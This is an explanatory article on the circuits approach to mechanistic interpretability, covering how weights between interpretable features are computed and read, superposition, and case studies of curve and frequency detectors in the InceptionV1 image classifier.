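# Reading a neural network's weights as connections between interpretable features

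## Features, weights and circuits

In the circuits framework, researchers study an artificial neural network as a graph. The nodes are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a wheel in a photograph. The edges are weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network performs its task, but it leaves no record of what any single weight is for. Researchers try to work this out by first finding the features and then interpreting the weights between them.

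The framework belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour through its internal computations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, first stated the framework in full in *Zoom In*. The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. The thread's contributors set out to examine InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts this work among the foundations of modern mechanistic interpretability. The field has since moved largely to language models.

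### What a layer computes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces another list, which becomes the input of the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the colour values of the pixels and the last holds a score for each category. Each number in the lists between them is the output of one neuron, and its value for a particular input is called that neuron's activation.

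In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. It then passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The usual choice in this literature is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one alone. For a whole layer at once, the computation is

*y* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

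where *x* is the list of incoming activations, *b* is the list of biases, and *W* is a matrix with one row of weights for each neuron in the layer. A positive weight means that activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. The nonlinearity matters because a stack of purely linear layers would collapse into a single matrix multiplication.

In an invented example, a neuron that responds to cars takes input from three earlier neurons, which respond to wheels, windows and fur. The weights are 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5, and the bias is −0.5. A street photograph gives the earlier neurons activations of 2, 1 and 0. The sum is 2.0 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 2.0, so the car neuron's activation is 2.0. A photograph of a dog beside a bicycle gives activations of 1, 0 and 2. The sum is 1.0 + 0 − 3.0 − 0.5 = −2.5, so ReLU sets the car neuron's activation to 0.

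### Features as directions

Each neuron in the example has one clear meaning, but neurons in real networks often do not. The framework therefore defines its nodes more generally, as directions in a layer's activation space. This space has one axis per neuron, so the activations of a layer with *n* neurons form a vector in *n* dimensions. A direction is a linear combination of neurons. In a layer of two neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. A single neuron is the special case in which only one coefficient is nonzero, such as (1, 0) for the first neuron.

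*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a representation as linear if each feature has its own direction and the layer's activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The features themselves can still be highly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, no weighted sum of pixels detects a dog. One reason to expect linear representations is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron there can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. Word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words, also provide evidence. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

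Whether features line up with single neurons depends partly on the architecture. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from all other directions and makes features more likely to align with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Word embeddings have no privileged basis, because one could multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically even though its embedding axes had different meanings.

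The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it counts an arbitrary mixture of cat and car as a feature just as much as cat. The second, a property that people can understand, excludes features that humans have not yet thought of. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez and colleagues now use the term more broadly, for any geometric structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept and affects related behaviour, including curved surfaces as well as directions. Reading weights relies on the narrower sense, because two directions in neighbouring layers have a definite weight between them and two curved surfaces generally do not.

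### The three claims

Olah and colleagues built the framework on three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features, forming circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" also claims that people can rigorously study and understand features and circuits. It calls its claims "deliberately speculative" and compares them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

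The first claim was disputed when Olah and colleagues wrote. Some researchers took the existence of meaningful neurons for granted. Others thought that apparent examples were misreadings, or that image networks respond mainly to texture and to patterns people cannot see. Olah and colleagues offered detailed case studies and, after thousands of hours of looking at neurons, judged that the typical neuron can be understood, or, if not, that some other direction can. This is expert opinion about a few vision models, not a measured rate. The claim has held up poorly for single neurons in language models, where Elhage and colleagues found that a neuron rarely matches one clean feature, but it survives for directions.

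The evidence for the third claim, usually called universality, was anecdotal in 2020, by the authors' own account. They had seen a couple of low-level features, including neurons that respond to curves, in several image networks of different design. To show that circuits also recur, they would have had to find the same features over several layers of many models, and then the same pattern of weights between those features. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review from late 2025, still treats universality as a hypothesis to prove. The framework can survive without universality, since a circuit can be real in one network even if it is absent from another, but researchers would have to start again with each new model.

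The second claim concerns weights. In the glossary to their essay, Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network whose nodes are neurons or directions. Two nodes have an edge between them if they are in adjacent layers. The edge carries the weight between the two neurons or, if the nodes are directions, a weight calculated from the layer's matrix. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, an edge is a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position. The circuits they studied often had fewer than a dozen features. They saw this as an advantage because a claim about a small circuit is falsifiable. Anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

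Later authors use "circuit" more loosely. In Barez and colleagues' definition, the nodes may be whole components of a model, each containing many weights, and the edges represent any flow of information between them. A researcher can find such a circuit by switching components off and observing the output, without reading any weights.

### Activations, attributions and weights

Three different quantities can describe the connection between a wheel neuron and a car neuron. An activation records how strongly a neuron responded to one particular input. An attribution measures how much one neuron contributed to another on that input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute it in the simplest way, as the activation of the source multiplied by the weight from source to target. The weight itself does not depend on the input at all. The two photographs from the invented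 example show the difference:

| Quantity | Street photograph | Dog beside a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the wheel neuron | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution, wheel to car | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Weight, wheel to car | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Activation of the fur neuron | 0 | 2 |
| Attribution, fur to car | 0 | −3.0 |
| Weight, fur to car | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The fur neuron is inactive on the street photograph, so its attribution is zero. Someone who studied only that photograph would have no reason to suspect that fur is evidence against a car. The weight of −1.5 shows this connection without any photograph of a dog.

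The main reason to read a network's weights is to learn what it does on inputs nobody has tried. Testing a network on examples, or explaining its response to one example at a time, covers only the inputs somebody chose, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, argues that the parameters (the weights and biases) offer a way round this problem because, although there may be hundreds of billions of them, they are a finite description of what the network does on every input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a recent study of a one-layer model, argues similarly that weights describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear.

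A weight describes only the direct effect of one feature on another. A weight of 1.0 from wheels to cars does not guarantee that wheels will ever switch the car neuron on, since other inputs may outweigh them, as fur did in the second photograph. The weight also does not show how often wheels appear in the data. An attribution establishes what mattered on one particular input, but not what would happen on others.

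Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare the task to reverse engineering a computer program that has been compiled from readable source code into machine instructions, with the weights as the instructions. Olah extends the comparison by likening the network's architecture to the processor that runs the program, its activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable stored there. An instruction such as *y* = *x* + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what *x* and *y* stand for. Similarly, a weight of −1.5 means nothing until one knows that it runs from a fur feature to a car feature, which is why the search for features comes before the reading of weights. The comparison assumes that a network has something like variables. A compiled program gets its variables from its source code, but a network starts as random numbers,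 and whether training produces anything that deserves to be called a variable is an empirical question.

Voss and colleagues also draw a contrast with neuroscience. Neuroscientists put great effort into mapping connectomes, the wiring diagrams of biological nervous systems. A connectome shows which cells connect to which, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. This is like knowing only which of a network's weights are not zero. People who study artificial networks can read every weight directly, at full precision. Even so, Voss and colleagues found that researchers seldom looked at weights beyond a network's first layer, where the inputs are pixels and need no interpretation.

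### Neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether some subtle resemblance might explain this, Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly excite the neuron. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

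Neurons with several meanings make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone doesn't show which one matters. A large positive weight might be there because one meaning of the first neuron is good evidence for one meaning of the second, with the other 24 connections as side effects.

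Neurons could be polysemantic even in a layer with exactly as many features as neurons. If the feature directions were at right angles to one another but rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron would look like a mixture of features, and a change of axes would separate them perfectly. A layer might instead represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This is a harder problem, because no choice of axes can then give each feature its own axis.

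A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles need only be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. Through superposition, a network can use these directions to store many more features than it has dimensions, provided that it can tolerate a small overlap between them. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear slightly active too.

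Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training very small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

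The pentagon shows why it matters that features are rarely active. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours and −0.81 along the two directions further away. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative bias can remove the small positive ones. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the reading is 0.62 for the absent feature between them and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. Superposition therefore works when features are seldom active together, as is the case for features that are absent from most inputs.

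These networks were tiny and trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Superposition has nonetheless become the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons in language models. If it is right, renaming or rotating the neurons will not make the weights readable. Researchers would need to find more directions than the layer has neurons, which later dictionary methods try to do. They should also expect some of the weights between those directions to reflect only the overlap between them.

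## What one weight between two features says

The weight between two neurons in adjacent layers is a single entry in the later layer's matrix. A feature that spans several neurons has no entry of its own, so researchers find the weight between two such features by combining entries of the matrix according to the features' directions.

### The edge formula

Suppose that a source feature has the write direction *d*, so that when it is active at strength *s* it adds *sd* to the layer's activations. The next layer multiplies its input by the matrix *W* and adds the biases *b*. A target feature reads the result along a direction *r*. This means taking the dot product with *r*: multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If *x* stands for everything else in the activations, the target receives

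*r* · (*W*(*sd* + *x*) + *b*) = *s*(*r* · *Wd*) + *r* · *Wx* + *r* · *b*

Only the term *s*(*r* · *Wd*) depends on the source. Its fixed factor, *r* · *Wd*, is the edge from the source to the target.

For example, suppose the rows of *W* are (1, 2) and (−1, 0.5), and the source writes along *d* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *Wd* = (0.6 + 1.6, −0.6 + 0.4) = (2.2, −0.2). If the target is the first neuron of the later layer, *r* = (1, 0) and the edge is 2.2. A second source that writes along *d*′ = (0.8, −0.6) gives *Wd*′ = (−0.4, −1.1), so its edge to the same target is −0.4, and neither edge is an entry of *W*.

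Olah and colleagues write the same calculation in their glossary as *n*₁*Wn*₂ᵀ, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two directions written as rows and ᵀ turns a row into a column. If *W* has one row for each later neuron, as here, *n*₁ is the target's direction and *n*₂ is the source's. If *W* has one row for each earlier neuron, the two swap places and the result is the same. When both directions are single neurons, the result is one entry of *W*.

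The edge exactly describes what the target receives before the nonlinearity. If the target reads a mixture of neurons after ReLU, the edge is approximate, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. For example, with *r* = (0.6, 0.8), no biases and only the first source active, at strength 1, the formula gives 1.32 − 0.16 = 1.16. But ReLU replaces the second neuron's −0.2 with zero, so the target receives 1.32.

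### Why read and write directions differ

The edge of 2.2 is also the dot product of *d* with (1, 2), the first row of *W*. The target therefore measures the earlier layer's activations by taking their dot product with that row. The best vector for measuring a feature is the feature's own write direction if all the features are at right angles to one another, but not if they overlap.

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) uses a short calculation to show how one feature can interfere with the reading of another. Suppose the activations are *au* + *bv*, where *u* and *v* are the write directions of two features, each of length 1, and *a* and *b* are the features' strengths. Reading along *u* gives *a* + *b*(*u* · *v*). The second term is the interference, also called cross-talk. If *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is *a* + 0.6*b*, so when only the second feature is active,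 at strength 1, the first appears to be active at 0.6.

Reading along (1, −0.75) removes the error. This vector has a dot product of 1 with *u* and 0 with *v*, so it returns exactly *a*. The feature's read direction is now about 37 degrees from its write direction, (1, 0). However, the read vector is 1.25 times as long as *u*, so it amplifies random noise by a quarter.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) states that a feature's read vector should have a dot product of 1 with its own write direction and 0 with the write direction of every other feature active at the same time. If the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, no set of read vectors can achieve this for all features at once. Different inputs activate different groups of features, so each feature's fixed read vector has to be a compromise.

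Costa and Tolooshams tested this on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. The encoder supplies the read directions and the decoder supplies the write directions. Their autoencoders had 16,384 features for one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. When the researchers let the read and write directions differ, features that were often strongly active together tended to have overlapping write directions, but the cross-talk between them stayed close to zero because the read directions compensated.

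A feature's read and write directions can differ greatly. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.57 between them, where 1 would mean they were the same. The similarity was lower for features with close neighbours, as the cross-talk argument predicts. Earlier work usually identified a feature with its write direction alone, but Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat it as a pair of vectors. Calculating an edge requires the source's write direction and the target's read direction, and using the wrong direction for either feature can change the result.

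### Sign, threshold and size

Feature strengths are normally zero or positive, so the first source in the worked example, with its edge of 2.2, excites the target, and the second, with its edge of −0.4, inhibits it. Whether the target becomes active also depends on its bias. With a bias of −5, the results are:

| Strength of first source (edge 2.2) | Strength of second source (edge −0.4) | Sum before ReLU | Target's activation |
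|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.6 − 5 = 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.4 − 5 = −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.6 − 1.2 − 5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.6 − 2.0 − 5 = −0.4 | 0 |

On its own, the first source affects the target's output only when its strength exceeds 5 ÷ 2.2, or about 2.27. Below that, it still brings the target closer to activation, so it can affect the output in combination with other inputs.

The size of an edge is harder to interpret than its sign. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so the network computes the same function if a unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) gives the simplest case, a network with one hidden unit that computes *u* ReLU(*vx* + *w*). For any positive number λ, replacing *u*, *v* and *w* with *u*/λ, λ*v* and λ*w*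 does not change the function.

Suppose the first source in the example is a ReLU unit whose outgoing weights are the entries of *d*. Rescaling it by 10 changes *d* to (0.06, 0.08) and the edge to 0.22. The unit's strength on the same input rises from 3 to 30, so it still contributes 6.6. The second source's edge is still −0.4. Ranking the sources by edge size would now put the second one first, although the network behaves as before.

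Rescaling doesn't change a weight's sign, because λ must be positive. It also doesn't change the product of the weights along a path from input to output, because each λ cancels. Lebeurrier and colleagues use these products to describe a network independently of its scaling, but they can't list them all for a realistic model, since even ResNet18, a modest image classifier, has on the order of 10⁵³ paths.

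A more practical way to compare sources is to combine the weight with data on how strongly each source is active. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) ranks units by the variance of their activations multiplied by the squared length of their outgoing weight vector. Rescaling the units doesn't change this product, but it can put a ranking by variance alone in any order. Setting the length of every write vector to 1 also fixes the scale, but a source that is usually active at 0.1 still contributes far less through an equal weight than one that is usually active at 10.

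### AND, OR and XOR

An edge contributes the same amount per unit of its source's strength, whatever else is active, so it cannot by itself make one source matter only when a second is present. The nonlinearity produces that kind of dependence.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) shows how to build logic gates from ReLU neurons whose inputs are 0 or 1. The neuron ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) computes AND. The sum is −1 when neither input is active, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are, so the output is positive only when both are active. With a bias of 0 instead of −1, the neuron computes OR, except that it outputs 2 when both inputs are active. Bates obtains an exact OR with a second layer. Both neurons have input weights of 1 and 1 and differ only in their bias.

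No single neuron of this kind can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. To do so, a neuron with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and bias *b* must not respond when neither input is active, so *b* ≤ 0. It must respond to each input alone, so *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0. Adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > −*b* ≥ 0. The neuron therefore also responds when both inputs are active, but XOR is false in that case.

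However, two neurons in a hidden layer are enough, because ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. This is a version of the absolute-value function, which Elhage and colleagues write as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) in their study of computation in superposition. The effective weight between two units that are not directly joined is called a virtual weight, and calculating it by multiplying weights across layers can be misleading. Here, the path from *x*₁ to the output has a weight of 1 through one neuron and −1 through the other, so the virtual weight is 0, even though changing *x*₁ always changes the answer. *Visualizing Weights* describes the same cancellation in real boundary detectors.

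Networks can also compute many ANDs at once with shared neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues in which each ReLU neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1. A neuron is active when at least two of its inputs are active. If few inputs are active at a time, a later linear step can approximate the AND of any pair by combining many of these neurons. The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. Because the ANDs share neurons, no individual weight in such a layer is specific to one AND.

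### When a weight means that X promotes Y

A positive edge from a feature labelled X to a feature labelled Y suggests that X promotes Y. This is true of the network's behaviour only if the labels are right, X is active in practice, and no other path cancels the effect. The claim should also correctly predict what happens when someone edits the weight.

Interpreting a weight correctly requires correct labels for both features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A researcher who has seen only its cat images might label it "cat face" and interpret a weight of 2 from it to a car neuron as meaning that cat faces promote cars. That interpretation would be wrong if training produced the weight because of the car fronts. An error in the target's label would be just as misleading.

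We can infer little about a feature's influence from its label, even when the label is correct. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten features in a language model that responded selectively to particular names. The features for Sid, Eve and Adam were the most selective, with ratios of 321, 165 and 80 to 1, but removing them had the three smallest effects. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. Ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the result doesn't support the assumption that the most selective features have the largest effects.

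A large weight has no effect if its source is always zero, as in a toy network from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). The network multiplies one number *x* by (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden activations, *x*, 0 and *x*. It then combines these with the weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0 + 0 + *x* = *x*. The second unit has the largest outgoing weight, 2, but it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third unit, whose weight is 1.

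Something similar can happen in language models. For one feature in *Circuit Insights* (2025), the vocabulary items with the strongest weights included "Penh" and "Gaulle", which were essentially random and unrelated to what the feature did. The feature became active mainly through strong input from an earlier feature. Some such large weights may come from interference between features that share dimensions. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) discount unused connections by multiplying the alignment between a write and a read direction by a measure of how much the two components are used together on real data. In the toy network, such a score would be zero for the unit with the weight of 2.

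Other paths between two neurons can cancel the effect of the direct weight between them. In a plain stack of layers, the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers is the only path between them, but many networks also let signals skip layers, which creates other paths. Suppose a wheel neuron has a weight of 1 to a car neuron and a weight of 1 to an intermediate bicycle neuron, which has a weight of −1 to the car neuron. If the wheel neuron's activation is 2 and the bicycle neuron has no other input and no bias, the car neuron receives 2 directly and −2 through the bicycle neuron. The wheel neuron then has no overall effect on the car neuron, even though the direct weight is positive.

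Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found opposing paths in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons and measured the response of 81 later units, chosen because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth or falsity. Sixty-eight responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Opposition can therefore be common, although this share may be unusual because of how the researchers chose the units.

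Some later units opposed the core neurons even before any intervention. This complicates ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes, because removing a core neuron removes both its push towards an answer and the opposition it triggers. The closer the match between a core neuron's write direction and a later unit's read weights, the stronger the measured connection tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But this measure ignored sign, so it could not distinguish the units that opposed the core neurons from those that reinforced them.

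In the two-neuron example, the first source is active at 3 and the target at 1.6. A researcher who wants to weaken the edge between them might change the entry 2 in *W* to 1. The edge falls from 2.2 to 1.4 and the sum becomes 3 × 1.4 − 5 = −0.8, so the target becomes inactive, as one would predict. But the second source's edge also changes from −0.4 to 0.2, going from inhibitory to excitatory, because a matrix entry affects the edges of every feature that uses the neuron. To change only the intended edge, the researcher could replace the first row of *W*, (1, 2), with (0.52, 1.36), which gives edges of 1.4 and −0.4.

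Liu and Deng tested weight-based predictions on a larger scale. From each feature's write direction, they calculated which token (a word or piece of a word) the feature should affect most in the model's output. They then set the feature to zero and measured the change in that token's logit, the model's score for it as the next token. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, the change was larger than for a control feature whose weights did not point to a coherent group of tokens. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. They compared the size of the changes but not their direction, so the results are stronger evidence that a feature affects a token than that it promotes the token.

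An edit can also have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the first hidden unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. For an input of 1, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1). Suppose a researcher replaces their component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with its value for an input of 3. The activations become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 2 + 1 = 3, as if this direction carried the input through the network. But the output changed only because the edit made the second unit nonzero, which never happens when the network runs normally.

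Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Each test sentence introduced two people, repeated the name of the one who was giving something to the other, and broke off where the recipient's name should come. The researchers trained a direction in one layer's neurons to capture the order of the names. Replacing the activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but replacing the activations of all the neurons in that layer slightly increased the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that had no connection to the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. If the direction had carried the information, removing a disconnected part should have made little difference.

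Checking that the edited activations are of normal size might not expose the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that an edit of this kind is never larger than the natural difference between the two inputs, but can still activate an unused path.

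## Reading the weights of an image network

The Circuits thread calculated edges of this kind throughout InceptionV1, usually with single neurons as the features. In a convolutional network, it counts each channel as one neuron, because a channel is one detector repeated at every position in the image. The name "mixed3b 345" refers to channel 345 of the layer mixed3b. The weights between two layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing one input channel and one output channel leaves a small grid of weights, which makes up one edge and is easy to draw. The difficulty is the number of grids. If the earlier layer has 256 channels and each grid is 5 by 5, a single neuron has 6,400 incoming weights.

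### Names for neurons

The researchers used feature visualization to label the two ends of a grid. In this method, a program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to raise a chosen neuron's activation. Anything in the final image that differs from noise is there because it raised the activation. Photographs that activate the neuron are weaker evidence of what causes the activation, because they also contain things that don't affect the neuron.

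For example, the neuron mixed4b 409 responds to photographs of dogs. It might be detecting only snouts, or a type of fur that grows only on heads. In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that the visualization showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged together, which suggests that the neuron detects whole dog heads. Voss and colleagues use such visualizations in place of neuron numbers on weight diagrams, and compare them to automatically generated variable names. But a visualization shows only the most extreme response, so the researchers also checked real images at several levels of activation.

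By Olah's count in the talk, the team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. The share was about 80 per cent in the early layers, where most of the detailed circuits come from.

### Plotting and factoring the weights

Once the neurons have names, the simplest diagram is a row of weight grids, one for each of a neuron's strongest inputs. For two related families of neurons, the grids can be arranged in a table, with one in each cell. One can also treat all the input weights at one position as a direction in the earlier layer and make a feature visualization of that direction. For a car neuron, this produces window-like images in the upper positions and wheel-like images in the lower ones. The method works badly where a neuron responds to several very different things at the same position.

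Voss and colleagues summarise many grids at once with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones. Each row of the large table is a position and each column is an input channel. One smaller table defines a few factors, which are weighted groups of channels, and the other gives each factor's strength at each position. In their one-sided version, the strengths can be negative but the channel weights cannot.

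An invented neuron that responds to fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right shows why this rule is useful:

| Position | Fine 1 | Fine 2 | Smooth 1 | Smooth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

One-sided NMF reduces the 12 weights to two groups, (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3). From left to right, the first group has strengths of 1, 0 and −1, and the second has −1, 0 and 1. If groups could contain negative numbers, the single group (2, 1, −1, −3) would reproduce the table, but it would mix fine and smooth texture. Because they cannot, inputs with opposite effects at the same position must go in different groups, which keeps the two textures separate.

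*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 neurons of this type in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer. They respond to fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas (low spatial frequency) on the other. The researchers had not expected this feature, but it helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

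Factoring the weights that connect six of these detectors to an earlier layer, conv2d2, gives one high-frequency factor and one low-frequency factor. In tests with generated patterns of varying frequency and rotation, each factor responded to its own range of frequencies, and rotation had little effect. All six detectors use the same two factors. Where one factor excites a detector, the other inhibits it, and the spatial arrangement of the weights determines which orientation the detector responds to.

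Some weights do not fit this account. Neuron conv2d2 181 detects contrasts in texture and has a spatial structure of its own. A detector that used this structure should have a stripe of positive weights down the middle of the grid. Instead, the neuron contributes much as an ordinary high-frequency input would.

Voss and colleagues list several drawbacks of factoring. A factor can itself be polysemantic. ReLU acts on neurons, not factors, so a factored diagram no longer shows where the nonlinearity applies. Different neurons also have different factors, which makes it hard to combine the diagrams into a picture of the whole network.

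### Expanded weights

Neurons often interact through an intermediate layer. Voss and colleagues call the virtual weights of these connections expanded weights. To calculate them, they usually replace each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one and then take the gradient, which is the rate at which the later neuron changes with the earlier one. In a purely linear network, the gradient equals the product of the weight matrices, so researchers can find that product without knowing how the software stores the weights.

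Expanded weights can reveal a simple pattern behind a complicated one. The strongest inputs to mixed3b 208 are five neurons in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that the combined effect of these neurons is to detect an absence of colour in the centre.

The same method lets researchers skip InceptionV1's bottleneck layers, where a 1×1 convolution compresses many channels into a few before a larger convolution. Bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic, so Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights and showed the result as a single grid. Many grids in their essay, including those for curve detectors, were made this way. The multiplication leaves out the ReLU between the two convolutions. If other inputs keep a bottleneck neuron's sum below zero, the neuron outputs zero, but the expanded weight through it stays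 the same.

The omission matters more for boundary detectors such as mixed3b 345. This neuron responds to a vertical boundary whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. It combines both kinds of high-low frequency detectors. Fine texture on the left excites one kind and inhibits the other, so the positive and negative paths cancel in the expanded weights, as in the XOR example, even though the texture affects the response.

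In InceptionV1, conv2d2 89 strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed mixed3b 345, but the effect almost disappears from the expanded weights. The expanded weights cancel when a later neuron gives similar weights to two detectors that differ only in which side has the fine texture. Later neurons often do this, so the cancellation is probably not rare. Among the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest total weights from high-low frequency detectors, Schubert and colleagues found eight that help to detect boundaries.

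Voss and colleagues suggest looking for the largest gradient that any input can produce, taking the gradient on a particular image, or factoring the gradients from many images. These methods can separate the two cases, but their results depend on which inputs the researcher finds or chooses. Avoiding that dependence was a main reason to read weights.

### Curve detectors

The best-studied circuit leads to ten curve detectors in mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and most strongly to those at a different orientation from the others. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

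Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 grid of weights connecting a simple curve detector to a full one with the same orientation. The large positive weights form a curve, and small negative or zero weights surround it. At each point, a curve in the image resembles a shorter curve running in the same direction, its tangent curve, so the simple detector excites the full one when it is active at several points along the curve. If the simple detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. If the two orientations are similar but not identical, the weights are often larger on the side where they match best.

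If one curve detector is a rotated version of another, its weights have roughly the same pattern, rotated by the same angle. Olah and colleagues call such a circuit equivariant. Equivariance greatly reduces the work of interpretation, since an explanation of one detector also covers its rotated copies. High-low frequency detectors are also equivariant, although their inputs, unlike those of curve detectors, are mostly insensitive to orientation.

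Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Feature visualization reliably produces curves.
2. The photographs that activate a detector most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and weaker activations go with less perfect curves.
3. Artificial images of curves activate the detectors near the expected orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect.
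4. When a photograph is rotated, one detector's activation falls as that of the next detector rises.
5. The incoming weights implement a recognisable method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that use the detectors respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves.
7. A network with hand-set weights, based on this understanding, behaves much like the original detectors.

The first four arguments concern behaviour and the last three rely on weights. The behavioural evidence is strongest at high activations. For mixed3b 379, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Almost all the images that activated the neuron strongly were curves, but those that activated it weakly were more mixed. The neuron is active at about 11 per cent of image positions, usually weakly. When each image counted in proportion to its activation, clear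 and imperfect curves together made up 55 per cent. The researchers attributed at least part of the rest to noise and to subtle curves that the labelling had missed.

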